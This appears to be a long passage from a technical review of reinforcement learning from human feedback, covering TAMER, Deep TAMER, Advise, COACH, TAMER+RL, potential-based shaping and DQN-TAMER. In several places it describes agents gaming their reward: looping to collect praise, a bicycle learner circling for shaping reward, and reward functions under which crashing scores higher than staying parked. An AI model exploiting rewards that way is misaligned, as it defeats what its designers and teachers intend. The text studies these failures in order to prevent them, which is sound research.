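The agent can collect more reward by looping because the praise stops when it reaches the goal. Knox and Stone therefore repeated the maze experiment, changing only what happened when the agent reached the water. It went straight back to the start, and the algorithm treated this as one more step in an endless task. If the right route yields an average reward of about 0.5 per step, the start is worth roughly 5 at γ = 0.9. Finishing in the earlier illustration is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, twice as much as the loop.

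After filtering, 107 workers remained. Their agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time a far-sighted agent had learned successfully from live human reward. Agents that received more praise were no longer more likely to fail.

Far-sightedness also had a benefit that TAMER lacks. Knox and Stone took the agents that had reached the water five times in training and started them from each of ten squares that were off the best route. Of the 19 agents trained at 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten. When the experimenters blocked the usual route just before the goal, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one agent at 0.9 and one at 1 did, and none at 0 or 0.7. The agents at 0.99 had apparently learned something about where the water was, whereas the short-sighted ones had learned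 only which way to turn on each square. The agents may have explored the side squares to different extents during training, which could explain some of the gap in the first test.

The problem returned when the algorithm could no longer plan over the whole maze. In larger tasks, an agent can usually update only the values of situations close to its own, so Knox and Stone built a version with the same limit. It took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the full planner. They attribute this to praise raising the value of squares the agent has already visited while unvisited squares remain at 0, which keeps the agent near the squares it knows. The teacher cannot correct this by rewarding squares near the goal, because the agent doesn't go there. Treating the task as endless made no significant difference to this version's overall success. It helped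 the 19 Mountain Car models at every discount factor from 0.3 up, but those learners too did much worse above 0.9 than at lower factors.

In the last experiment, the maze had a pit closer to the start than the water, so that constant punishment would drive an agent into the pit. The agent with the full planner and an endless task again did best. Among agents whose task ended at the water or the pit, those with the restricted planner succeeded more often than those with the full one (p = 0.04), probably because the restricted planner was worse at finding the loops. Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning for practical use and more research on far-sighted learning in endless tasks. Their advice seems right on this evidence, although all the live far-sighted training took place in a maze of 30 squares.

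### Deep TAMER

The early TAMER agents relied on a few features chosen by a designer, such as column heights. *Deep TAMER*, by Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), replaces the simple regression model with a deep neural network, so that an agent can learn from screen images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a figure, releases the ball and can make it swerve once on the way to the pins. The agent receives the two latest screen images, which together contain 51,200 numbers.

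Fifteen minutes of button presses are far too few to train a network of that size from scratch, so Warnell and colleagues trained the front part before the teacher arrived. It learned to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct them. This part then stayed fixed, and the teacher's feedback trained only a small network behind it. The algorithm also stored every press with the moments it might refer to, and trained on samples from this store every ten steps. Teachers pressed a button only about once every 25 steps, so the network could learn a good deal between presses.

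Credit assignment changed as well. For each press, Deep TAMER minimizes

credit × (predicted reward − given reward)²

for every recent moment separately. A +1 thus pulls the prediction for each of those moments towards the full +1, with a force that depends on its credit. Warnell and colleagues allowed for delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds. At about 20 steps per second, one press reaches back over some 76 steps, each with a credit of about 1.3%. A single press therefore reveals very little about which action was good, and the network has to find out from what many presses have in common.

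Nine people trained an agent for 15 minutes each, after a ten-minute practice session. Within seven minutes the agents' average score had passed their trainers' average, and by the end it had passed a professional games tester's score. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Double DQN and A3C, two leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, also made no useful progress in 15 minutes. Even after days of training, such algorithms scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270.

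Bowling suits human teachers particularly well because the score arrives long after the choice of position that affects it, while a person can see at once that the figure is standing in the wrong place. The trainers had also played only two games each, so beating them was not very difficult. The result is good evidence that people can teach a skill they do not have, but a game with quick and frequent points would have been a harder test of whether the teacher was needed.

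### What has become of TAMER

Researchers still use TAMER, mostly to study teachers or as a baseline for newer methods. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applies it to recorded voice feedback, with a discount factor of 0 and a delay curve that gives recent actions most of the credit. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) uses it to examine how a robot's appearance relates to people's positive bias. *GUIDE* (2024), which learns from continuous ratings, adapts Deep TAMER to continuous actions such as steering, as a strong baseline. Ji and Chen compare ratings instead of using them raw, and also pool the reward models of many teachers to reduce the effect of any one person's quirks.

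*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates methods that add a signal to the environmental reward from methods that replace it. TAMER and Deep TAMER use no environmental reward. Newer robot systems tend to keep the task's reward and collect richer human feedback than approval. In *OHP-RL* (2026), for example, a robot arm learns three manipulation tasks from a sparse task reward and from the moments when a person takes over the controls.

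*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems that replace the human teacher with a large pretrained model. The model uses camera images to produce the score or preference that the learner optimizes, though tests on real robots still cover only a few tasks. Unlike a person, the model can give feedback on every step without fatigue. However, if it gives a far-sighted learner generous rewards for partial progress, positive circuits can arise just as they do with human reward.

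## Feedback as a judgement of the learner's policy

TAMER avoids loops of praise, but it stores a predicted reward for each action, so it works best when the teacher rewards the same action the same way each time. A learner can instead treat feedback as a judgement of its policy. "Good" may then mean that the action was right, or that it was better than what the learner usually does in that situation. Researchers have built algorithms on both interpretations, and the choice between them matters most once the teacher begins to praise less.

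### Counting labels

Advise, the algorithm that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Policy Shaping*, takes "good" to mean "right". The teacher can only call an action right or wrong, and the algorithm treats each label as evidence from a fallible witness. Let C be the teacher's accuracy, the probability that a label is correct. Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is right, the probability of those labels is proportional to C^r (1 − C)^w. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)^r C^w. With even odds before any labels arrive, Bayes' rule divides the first expression by the sum of the two. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

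P(right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

where d is r − w, the surplus of "right" labels over "wrong" ones. For C = 0.8 and d = 2, this is 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. A surplus of one gives 0.80, and a surplus of four gives more than 0.99, so further praise soon adds very little. If the teacher is correct only half the time, the answer is 0.5 however many labels there are.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that the teacher considers only one action right in each state. An action is therefore more likely to be right if the teacher has labelled the alternatives wrong.

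The agent separately uses the environmental reward to estimate the probability that each action is best. Griffith and colleagues do this with a version of Q-learning that keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. The agent samples from these distributions many times and counts how often each action has the highest value. Advise multiplies the resulting probability by the one from the labels, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

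Suppose a frog at the edge of a road can hop or wait. The game's rewards so far give hopping a 30% chance of being the better choice, and a teacher with C = 0.8 has given hopping two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. The labels alone give hopping a probability of 94% and waiting 6%. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 for hopping and 0.7 × 0.06 for waiting, so the frog hops with a probability of about 87%. If the teacher had stayed silent, the labels would have given 50% each and the frog would have hopped 30% of the time, based on the game's rewards alone. If later rewards raise the chance that waiting is better to 99%, the probability of hopping drops to 14%, although the two labels still count in full. The task's rewards can therefore outweigh the teacher's labels without anyone having to decide when the teacher's influence should fade.

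Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two sources err independently. The formula for the labels also assumes that errors in different labels are independent. Cederborg and colleagues concede that a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. At C = 0.8, five "right" labels raise the probability above 99.9%, even if all five come from one misunderstanding.

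### Sparse and unreliable teachers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher, and could set how accurate its feedback was and how often it gave it. They compared Advise with three methods that turn labels into numerical rewards. The strongest of these was usually action biasing, which adds a bonus for praised actions when the agent chooses what to do. In the table, 0 means the agent did no better over 300 games than it did by learning from the game alone, 1 is the maximum, and a negative figure means the teacher made it do worse.

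| Simulated teacher | Pac-Man: Advise | Pac-Man: action biasing | Frogger: Advise | Frogger: action biasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correct | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Labels 10% of actions, always correct | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Labels every action, 55% correct | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Labels half the actions, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

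Advise gained most from a perfect teacher and lost almost nothing with a nearly useless one. But it had an advantage in the comparison because it was given the teacher's true accuracy, while the other methods kept settings chosen for the perfect teacher. In a further test, the true accuracy was 0.8 and Advise was given a wrong estimate. With an estimate of 0.55, it learned hardly faster than without a teacher. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but it is risky because, by the formula, a single mistaken "wrong" then rules out the action, whatever the environmental reward, until another label cancels the mistake.

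The other methods also needed new settings for a larger game. In a version of Frogger with 33,360 labelled states, their teacher's influence faded long before the agent had learned the game, and they did about as well as an agent with no teacher. Advise still helped without any adjustment.

Advise scored higher at Pac-Man with labels from real people than with a simulated teacher. Cederborg and colleagues used volunteers' judgements of Pac-Man videos as the labels, with C set to 0.7. On one board, the average score over 1,000 games was 426 without a teacher, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with the volunteers' labels. On another, the scores were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and called every departure from it wrong, whereas people recognized several ways to win. More recently, *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain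 Human Guidance* (2025) uses policy shaping to bias a learner's exploration.

The volunteers judged recordings, so they never saw the learner improve. Advise assumes that whether an action is right stays the same throughout training, which fails when the teacher's standards rise. After five "right" labels for a dog turning its head, Advise needs five "wrong" labels just to return to even odds.

### The same step, praised and punished

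In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people judge an action differently depending on what the learner usually does. Online workers trained a cartoon dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green tiles. The experimenters told them that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and showed them how it behaved. Bad dogs walked straight across the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

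Each worker watched three walks and responded to every step on a scale from −50 to 50. The dog followed a script. On the first two walks it behaved as the worker had been led to expect, and on the third every dog took the detour. The experimenters compared responses to the first step of the third walk, which was identical for everyone.

Workers gave this step an average of 9.8 if they had seen a bad dog, −18.3 if they had seen an alright dog, and −10.8 if they had seen a good dog. The bad-dog group differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01), but the other two did not differ significantly from each other. Tiredness could explain why earlier studies found that people give less feedback as training goes on, but it cannot easily explain this result, because all three groups had watched the same number of walks.

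MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than what the current policy would achieve on average in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the average of the Q-values in state s, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. An action can therefore earn praise at one stage of training and punishment at another. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. While the learner nearly always picks the worst, the middle one has an advantage of about 0.5. Once it nearly always picks the best, the middle one's advantage is about −0.5. The dog trainer who stops clicking for a turn of the head is following the same pattern.

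The experiment does not fit the formula exactly. A dog that takes the detour every time does no better or worse than usual, so the advantage of its first step is 0, but people gave that step −18.3. They may have been comparing the dog partly with its own past and partly with the route it should have taken. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes advantage as a more accurate account of human feedback than a fixed reward. The experiment supports that claim, but it does not show that people give feedback in proportion to advantage.

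### A person in place of the critic

Many reinforcement learning algorithms have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on their finding, gives the critic's job to the teacher. Its policy is a set of action probabilities that depend on adjustable parameters θ, and after feedback f on action a in state s it applies the update

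θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of the action and α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves them that way, negative feedback moves them the opposite way, and zero leaves them alone. Dividing by the probability compensates for the fact that common actions receive more updates than rare ones.

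For example, a policy with two actions and one parameter, θ, might choose the good action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the probability is 50%, and the fraction in the update is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1 and feedback of 0.5, θ rises to 0.25 and the probability rises to about 56%.

"Convergent" refers to a known theorem about updates of this kind. If the average feedback on each action equals its Q-value minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state, the updates follow the slope of the expected return. The policy then climbs to a local optimum, which no small change can improve but which may be much worse than the best policy. Advantage meets this condition, and it still does if the teacher lowers every rating in a state by the same amount, because a uniform shift cancels out on average. Ji and Chen try to remove drifting standards from the ratings before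 learning, but a drift that affects every action in a state equally would not systematically harm COACH.

The teacher still has to judge the differences between actions correctly under the learner's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that this would require the teacher to inspect that policy directly. In practice, people have to guess the policy from the behaviour they see.

COACH can learn the wrong policy from other kinds of feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, point out that its updates ignore the discount factor. In their example, the learner chooses between 10 points now and 4 points now followed by 10 at the next step. The second option is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH learns to choose it whatever the value of γ when the teacher gives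 the points as feedback. Their variant, E-COACH, gives less weight to feedback from later in an attempt, and they prove that it converges when the teacher reports rewards, whether actions are right or wrong, or advantages.

These proofs guarantee less than they seem to. The policy may converge to a local optimum or get stuck at a saddle point. The proof for right-or-wrong labels assumes that the algorithm comes close to an optimal policy and that the labels are summed over a task that never ends. If the task stops at the goal, the learner can again fall into the loops that Knox and Stone found.

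### From a grid to a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER on a small grid, using three kinds of simulated feedback. When the teacher gave each action's advantage as feedback, COACH learned best, while 29% of the TAMER runs made no progress in 100 attempts. When the teacher praised every right action by the same amount, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, and Q-learning got stuck repeating loops of actions that earned praise. COACH therefore does not depend on praise that fades. With only the task's sparse reward, Q-learning was best, and COACH did poorly until the experimenters let feedback reach earlier actions. The simplified TAMER added up the feedback on each action instead of correcting a prediction, so its failures are weak evidence about the original algorithm.

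The robot trial used TAMER's usual method of prediction. The TurtleBot, a wheeled robot with a camera, chose a movement every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer rewarded it with a game controller. COACH keeps an eligibility trace, a running record in which older actions count for less, so that one press can credit a series of actions. After an ordinary press of +1 or −1, an action from a second earlier got about a fifth as much credit as the latest one. After a special press worth +4, an action from a minute earlier still got over 80% as much.

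The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. To teach one of them, going to a cylinder, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave feedback of +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at this one and at going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer was a co-author who deliberately reduced praise over time, which suits COACH and harms TAMER. The trial shows what a skilled teacher can do with COACH, but not how well ordinary users would do.

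Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural networks that learn from screen images. Deep COACH learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room in Minecraft within 10 to 15 minutes, from fewer than 100 button presses. Plain COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action regardless of feedback. Deep COACH therefore includes a bonus for keeping the action probabilities fairly even, so that a few presses can change what the agent does. In the patrol task, the trainers gave almost no feedback once the agent behaved correctly. But the two trainers were again authors, who knew that the algorithm could cope without feedback.

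Wrong feedback does more harm when feedback is scarce. In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) used a scripted teacher and found that Deep COACH could slowly learn to balance a pole even when 40% of the labels were wrong, as long as the labels kept coming. When labels were limited, its performance got worse and it eventually unlearned the task. Their remedy trains a classifier on a few dozen labels, usually all correct, to filter out suspicious feedback and reverse the most suspicious. It worked well with 30% of the labels wrong and less reliably with 40%, but the algorithm had to be given the share of wrong labels in advance.

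### When praise fades

Suppose a good action is worth 1 and a bad one 0. If the learner chooses the good action half the time, it gets 0.5 on average, so the good action's advantage is 0.5. When it chooses the good action 95% of the time, the average rises to 0.95 and the good action's advantage falls to 0.05. Meanwhile, the bad action's advantage falls from −0.5 to −0.95. A teacher whose feedback followed the advantage would almost stop praising and would react more strongly to the few remaining mistakes.

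COACH can learn correctly from this teacher because praise of 0.05 still makes the good action slightly more likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues add that fading praise saves the teacher effort and removes the need to declare that training is over. Silence doesn't disrupt Advise either, since the labels it already has keep their full weight.

A learner that treats praise as the reward to expect can abandon a good action that the teacher has never disapproved of. Suppose it predicts 0.5 for the good action and 0.2 for a rival that the teacher mildly praised early on, and each update corrects a fifth of the error. If praise for the good action drops to 0.05, the prediction falls to 0.41, then 0.34, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.197, so the learner switches to the rival after five rounds.

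MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on the TurtleBot. They used TAMER to teach it to stay still when it saw the ball, giving many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw the cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward. They designed this case to show the weakness, so we can't infer from it how often this happens in ordinary training. It suggests that a teacher using the original TAMER should stop praising all at once rather than taper off, because that algorithm makes no update when the teacher is silent. In Sophie's Kitchen, even an abrupt stop lowers the action's value, since each update then contains only the kitchen's reward.

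The argument for fading praise depends on why the teacher praises. Ho and colleagues' participants kept praising correct steps after the dog had mastered the task, when the advantage of those steps was 0. This habitual praise does little harm if the action is the best one available. But if the learner has settled on the middle action of the three above and the teacher keeps praising it out of habit, COACH makes that action increasingly likely, and the learner may never discover the better one.

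A teacher who praises everything to be encouraging can also entrench the action the learner already favours. If the learner picks actions at random according to their probabilities, equal praise for all of them cancels out on average. But Deep COACH always takes the most probable action so that the teacher can follow what it is doing, so only that action gets praised.

When the agent always takes its most probable action, it is also hard for the teacher to know when to stop. In a choice between two actions, one with a probability of 51% looks fully mastered because the agent takes it every time. A single stray punishment could still reverse the choice, so a teacher who stops giving feedback at that point has stopped too soon. COACH makes no update when the feedback is zero, whether the teacher is satisfied or has left the room, so without an environmental reward the policy stays as it was.

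## Combining human reward with the task's own reward

A learner can keep improving after its teacher stops giving feedback if the task provides its own reward. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes human reward as rich in information but flawed, and environmental reward as flawless but poor in information.

Human reward is informative because people look ahead, as with the bad move in checkers. But it is also flawed, since teachers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. The environmental reward is flawless by definition, because the best policy in a Markov decision process is whichever one earns the highest return.

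This contrast is a reason to reduce the teacher's influence over time. A beginner gains a lot from quick, rough feedback, as the TAMER agents did in their first few attempts at Mountain Car. Once the learner has made good estimates from the environmental reward, the teacher can add little, and the teacher's mistakes start to hold it back. Knox and Stone therefore required the teacher's influence to shrink over time, which in effect lets the designer rather than the teacher decide when the teaching ends. As that influence fades, the best policies become the ones that would have been best without a teacher.

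### Eight ways to use a model of the teacher

In their approach, TAMER+RL, a person first trains a TAMER agent, which produces a model of that person's rewards, Ĥ(s, a). The person then gives no further rewards. A second learner uses the fixed model as an aid while it learns from the environmental reward with Sarsa, an algorithm related to Q-learning that was compared with TAMER in Mountain Car.

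In 2010 Knox and Stone tried eight ways of using the model, and four worked well. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), they named those four and tested them again.

| Method | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β · Ĥ(s, a) |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β · Ĥ(s, a), both in the value update and when choosing an action |
| Action biasing | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β · Ĥ(s, a), only when choosing an action |
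| Control sharing | With probability β (at most 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise choose as usual |

The number β sets how much weight the model gets. In 2010, Knox and Stone multiplied β by 0.98 after each attempt at the task, except in Q augmentation, where they kept it constant.

The remaining methods were less successful. One gave the learner the model's prediction as an extra input feature, and another trained the Q-values to match the model before learning began. A third added an action, "do what the TAMER agent would do". The eighth method used the model as the potential in potential-based shaping, which is explained below.

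Knox and Stone tested all eight methods on Mountain Car, using the models of two of the 19 trainers from their earlier study, one typical and one the best of the group. Each learner made 500 attempts. Action biasing earned the most total reward with both models, followed by control sharing. Only these two methods earned more than the best trainer's own TAMER agent. The benefit went beyond a faster start. Almost all the methods that beat plain Sarsa after 500 attempts had also done better than Sarsa did after 1,000, when it still needed about 99 to 103 steps to reach the goal.

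The extra feature and the extra action did worst. Knox and Stone suspect that the extra feature failed because its weight affects the value of every situation, so correcting the estimate for one situation disturbs the estimates for all the others.

The learner's initial Q-values also mattered. Every step in Mountain Car gives a reward of −1, so the true Q-values are negative, and values that start at 0 can only fall. A learner that follows the teacher's advice keeps trying the recommended action and lowering its value, so the untried actions, still at 0, begin to look better. When the values started at about −120, roughly the return a good policy would get from the hardest starting points, good actions could gain value from experience, and nearly every combination worked better. Plain Sarsa did best with values starting at 0, so a designer who tuned the learner before adding the teacher would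 have picked the wrong setting.

### Steering the choice or changing the values

For the 2012 comparison, Knox and Stone kept Mountain Car and added cart pole, in which the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up. One of the two researchers trained the human model for cart pole. A method counted as a full success only if it beat both plain Sarsa and the TAMER agent, over the whole run and at the end.

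Action biasing and control sharing passed all four tests on both tasks. On cart pole, Q augmentation also passed all four but earned significantly less than those two, while reward shaping made no significant difference to Sarsa even at its best setting. On Mountain Car, Q augmentation and reward shaping both beat plain Sarsa but not the TAMER agents over the whole run. The ranking stayed the same when Knox and Stone varied β over a wide range, which they did because a method that works only at one value is of little practical use.

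They conclude that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the value update. Q augmentation does both and performed in between. The likely reason for this pattern is that reward shaping mixes the teacher's opinions into the Q-values, where they remain after β fades until new experience corrects them. With action biasing, the learner may follow bad advice, but it records the reward that results. Its Q-values are therefore accurate for the actions it has tried, and usable when the advice fades.

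Most researchers had nevertheless proposed reward shaping for combining the two signals, presumably because both are called reward. Sophie's Kitchen uses a version of it, with the player's raw reward in place of a model's prediction. The comparison covers only two small tasks and used a finished model instead of a live teacher, so it can't show how badly the kitchen's design did with its own players. It does suggest that Sophie would have learned more from the same mouse drags if they had influenced only what it tried next.

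### How long a mistake lasts

Suppose a learner that uses action biasing in Mountain Car can choose between actions a and b. Their Q-values are −40 and −42, so b would take two steps longer to reach the goal. The teacher mistakenly preferred b, and the human model predicts a reward of −0.5 for a and +1 for b. β starts at 4 and is multiplied by 0.98 after each attempt. For simplicity, the Q-values stay fixed.

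On the first attempt the scores are

a: −40 + 4 × (−0.5) = −42

b: −42 + 4 × 1 = −38

and the learner takes b. The model favours b by 1.5β and the Q-values favour a by 2, so b wins as long as β is above about 1.33. The weight is 1.34 on attempt 55 and 1.32 on attempt 56. The learner therefore repeats the teacher's mistake up to about attempt 55 and then drops it.

Under action biasing, the learner drops a mistake sooner the more steps it wastes. If b took only half a step longer on average, the learner would keep choosing it until about attempt 123. If b took ten steps longer, the learner would never choose it, because the model gives b an advantage of at most 6. Under control sharing, a learner that starts by always following the model takes b every time on the first attempt and still about a third of the time on attempt 56, whether b takes half a step longer or ten. In 2010 action biasing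 earned significantly more over the run than control sharing, but in 2012 neither was clearly ahead.

A real learner's Q-values would change while β fades, which makes the schedule hard to choose. If β fades before the learner has found out that a is better, the advice ends too early, and if it fades long afterwards, the learner wastes attempts on b. Advise avoids this problem because it needs no schedule.

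### A teacher who can come back

Reducing β with each attempt makes sense only if all the teaching comes first. By attempt 200, β has shrunk to less than 2% of its starting value, so a teacher who steps in then has little influence. The second half of the 2012 paper therefore replaces the schedule with a rule that lets the teacher step in at any time. The teacher's influence grows where they have recently been training and decays everywhere when training stops.

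The learner describes each situation by a list of features, each of which is active, to a degree between 0 and 1, in one region of the task. For every feature it stores a trace, also between 0 and 1, which shows how recently the teacher trained in that region. The weight of the human model is

β = c · (e · f) / ‖f‖₁

where f holds the current feature values, e holds the traces, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature values and c is the maximum weight. In other words, β is c times the average trace of the features that are active now. While training is on, each trace rises at every step:

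eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + 0.2 · fᵢ).

While training is off, the learner multiplies all the traces by a decay factor at every step.

Suppose the teacher trains the car for five steps at the bottom of the valley, where one feature has the value 1 and the others are 0. The trace there reaches 1, and the human model has its full weight, which was 100 for action biasing in Mountain Car. On a slope where nobody has trained, the trace is 0 and the car follows its own Q-values. If the teacher then switches training off, with a decay factor of 0.99 (chosen here for illustration), the weight in the valley falls below the 1.33 of the earlier example after about 430 steps, or about four attempts of ordinary length, and the model no longer changes that choice. Eventually the learner learns from the task alone, although the teacher can restore the model's influence by training again.

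Knox and Stone gave the trainer a button to switch training on and off, so that a person could watch without teaching. With training off, the agent stops updating the human model but still updates its Q-values. The rule for the traces depends on whether training is on, not on key presses, so silence has a different effect in each setting. A trainer who leaves training on and watches silently would keep the human model's influence high, while one who switches it off would let the influence decay.

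The experiment used action biasing and control sharing on Mountain Car and cart pole. Training began either at once or after the agent had learned alone for 20 attempts in Mountain Car or 25 in cart pole. One of the researchers did all the training, with three runs per condition, which is too few to show statistical significance. Every condition did better than plain Sarsa. The smallest improvement was from control sharing with late training on cart pole, which earned almost twice as much reward as Sarsa.

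Teaching from the start earned more over the whole run than teaching later. However, when Knox and Stone compared agents over the same number of attempts after training began, those that had first learned alone did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, although they received fewer attempts' worth of training. The researchers call this conclusive, which is too strong for three runs each. If the result holds up, a teacher who starts by staying passive loses some time but can build on what the agent has already learned from the task.

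Learning from both signals at once also makes teaching harder. Control sharing switches abruptly between two policies, so the agent may do something sensible and something foolish within a second, and the teacher has trouble telling which was which. A learner that obeys the teacher completely behaves more steadily but discards what it has learned from the task. Building up the traces gradually is a compromise, because the agent's own policy stays visible for the first few steps and the teacher can judge it.

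### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Instead of fading the extra reward, a designer can restrict its form so that it never changes which policy is best. The usual example of why this is necessary is a learner riding a bicycle to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm gave it extra reward for progress in 1998, and Bahrpeyma recounts that it learned to ride in circles to collect the extra reward repeatedly. A positive circuit of human praise causes the same failure.

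In 1999 Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping avoids it. The designer assigns every state a number Φ, its potential, which might express how promising the state is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Take again an agent one step from its goal, with a discount factor of 0.9. Give its present state a potential of 1, and give both the goal and the state behind the agent a potential of 0. Stepping back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, and returning earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Going back and forth forever is worth

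(−1 + 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = −1.

Walking into the goal earns 0.9 × 0 − 1, which is also −1. The shaping still rewards the step forward, but it adds no incentive to loop, so whether looping or finishing is better depends only on the environmental reward.

This works in general because the agent gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, and after discounting the two amounts cancel in the return. Only the negative of the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every policy. The proof assumes that the potentials are bounded and don't change during learning. In a task that ends, the final states should have a potential of 0, or at least one that doesn't depend on the last action. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to potentials that do change, as long as each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the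 state it reaches.

The guarantee covers only the policy the learner eventually reaches, so a misleading potential can still slow learning down. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that potential-based shaping has the same effect on a learner's choices as starting every Q-value at the potential of its state. This holds when the learner has a separate Q-value for each state and action, and only the differences between Q-values affect its choices. In that sense, the potential is a first guess that experience then corrects.

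People don't naturally give potential-based reward. If a teacher praises a step forward with 0.8 and punishes a step back with 0.2, the agent gains 0.6 each time it goes back and forth, which no set of potentials would produce. In their eighth method, Knox and Stone tried to derive a potential from human reward by setting Φ(s) to the highest reward that the model predicts for any action in s. This method had less effect than any of the others. They infer that human reward mostly indicates which action is better in a given state, and little about which states are better. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about states. In any case, the conversion discards the most useful information in the reward. If the teacher praises action b and punishes action a, the state's potential records the praise but not which action earned it.

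### When the feedback stops early

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, applied action biasing to deep neural networks. One network learns Q-values from the environmental reward, and a separate one learns to predict human reward as Deep TAMER does. They meet only in the choice of action:

action = the a with the highest α_q · Q(s, a) + α_h · H(s, a).

Both weights start at 1. The human weight shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 at every step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps.

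The tests used simulated teachers that could only approve or disapprove, reacted up to two steps late, missed some actions and, in some tests, stopped giving feedback after 30 attempts. In a small maze, the teacher approved of any move that shortened the distance to the goal, but it ignored the walls and so disapproved of necessary detours. In the other task, a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger.

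In the maze, adding the feedback to the environmental reward helped when the feedback was immediate. When it was delayed, the agent did about as well as one with no teacher. Deep TAMER did especially badly when feedback was infrequent, and it stopped improving once the feedback ended. DQN-TAMER kept improving after that and did best in both tasks. A small robot car using DQN-TAMER also learned a real maze from a person's facial expressions, even though the camera system confused approval and disapproval about 15% of the time.

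DQN-TAMER assumes that the teacher will eventually leave, so it reduces the weight on human reward at the same rate whether the teacher is giving feedback at every step or has already left. A teacher who returns late therefore has little influence on the learner. The traces in simultaneous TAMER+RL would have prevented this.

### When the environmental reward is wrong

These experiments show that a learner can recover from a bad teacher. But they all measure success by the environmental reward, so they can't show what happens when that reward is wrong and the teacher is right.

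Whoever writes the environmental reward can also make mistakes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train cars. For nine of the papers, they could calculate the return of a car that stays parked and of a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

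Suppose, for example, that a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 5 for a collision. On a two-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, while staying parked earns 0. If the designer raises the penalty to 30, crashing halfway scores −20. But a completed trip earns 20, so a car that crashes on just under half its trips, or about once every three kilometres, still has a better average than a parked one.

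Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine published functions. Even under the strictest, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk driver of 16 or 17. They hold eight of the functions to the standards of real roads and exempt the ninth, which came from a racing video game.

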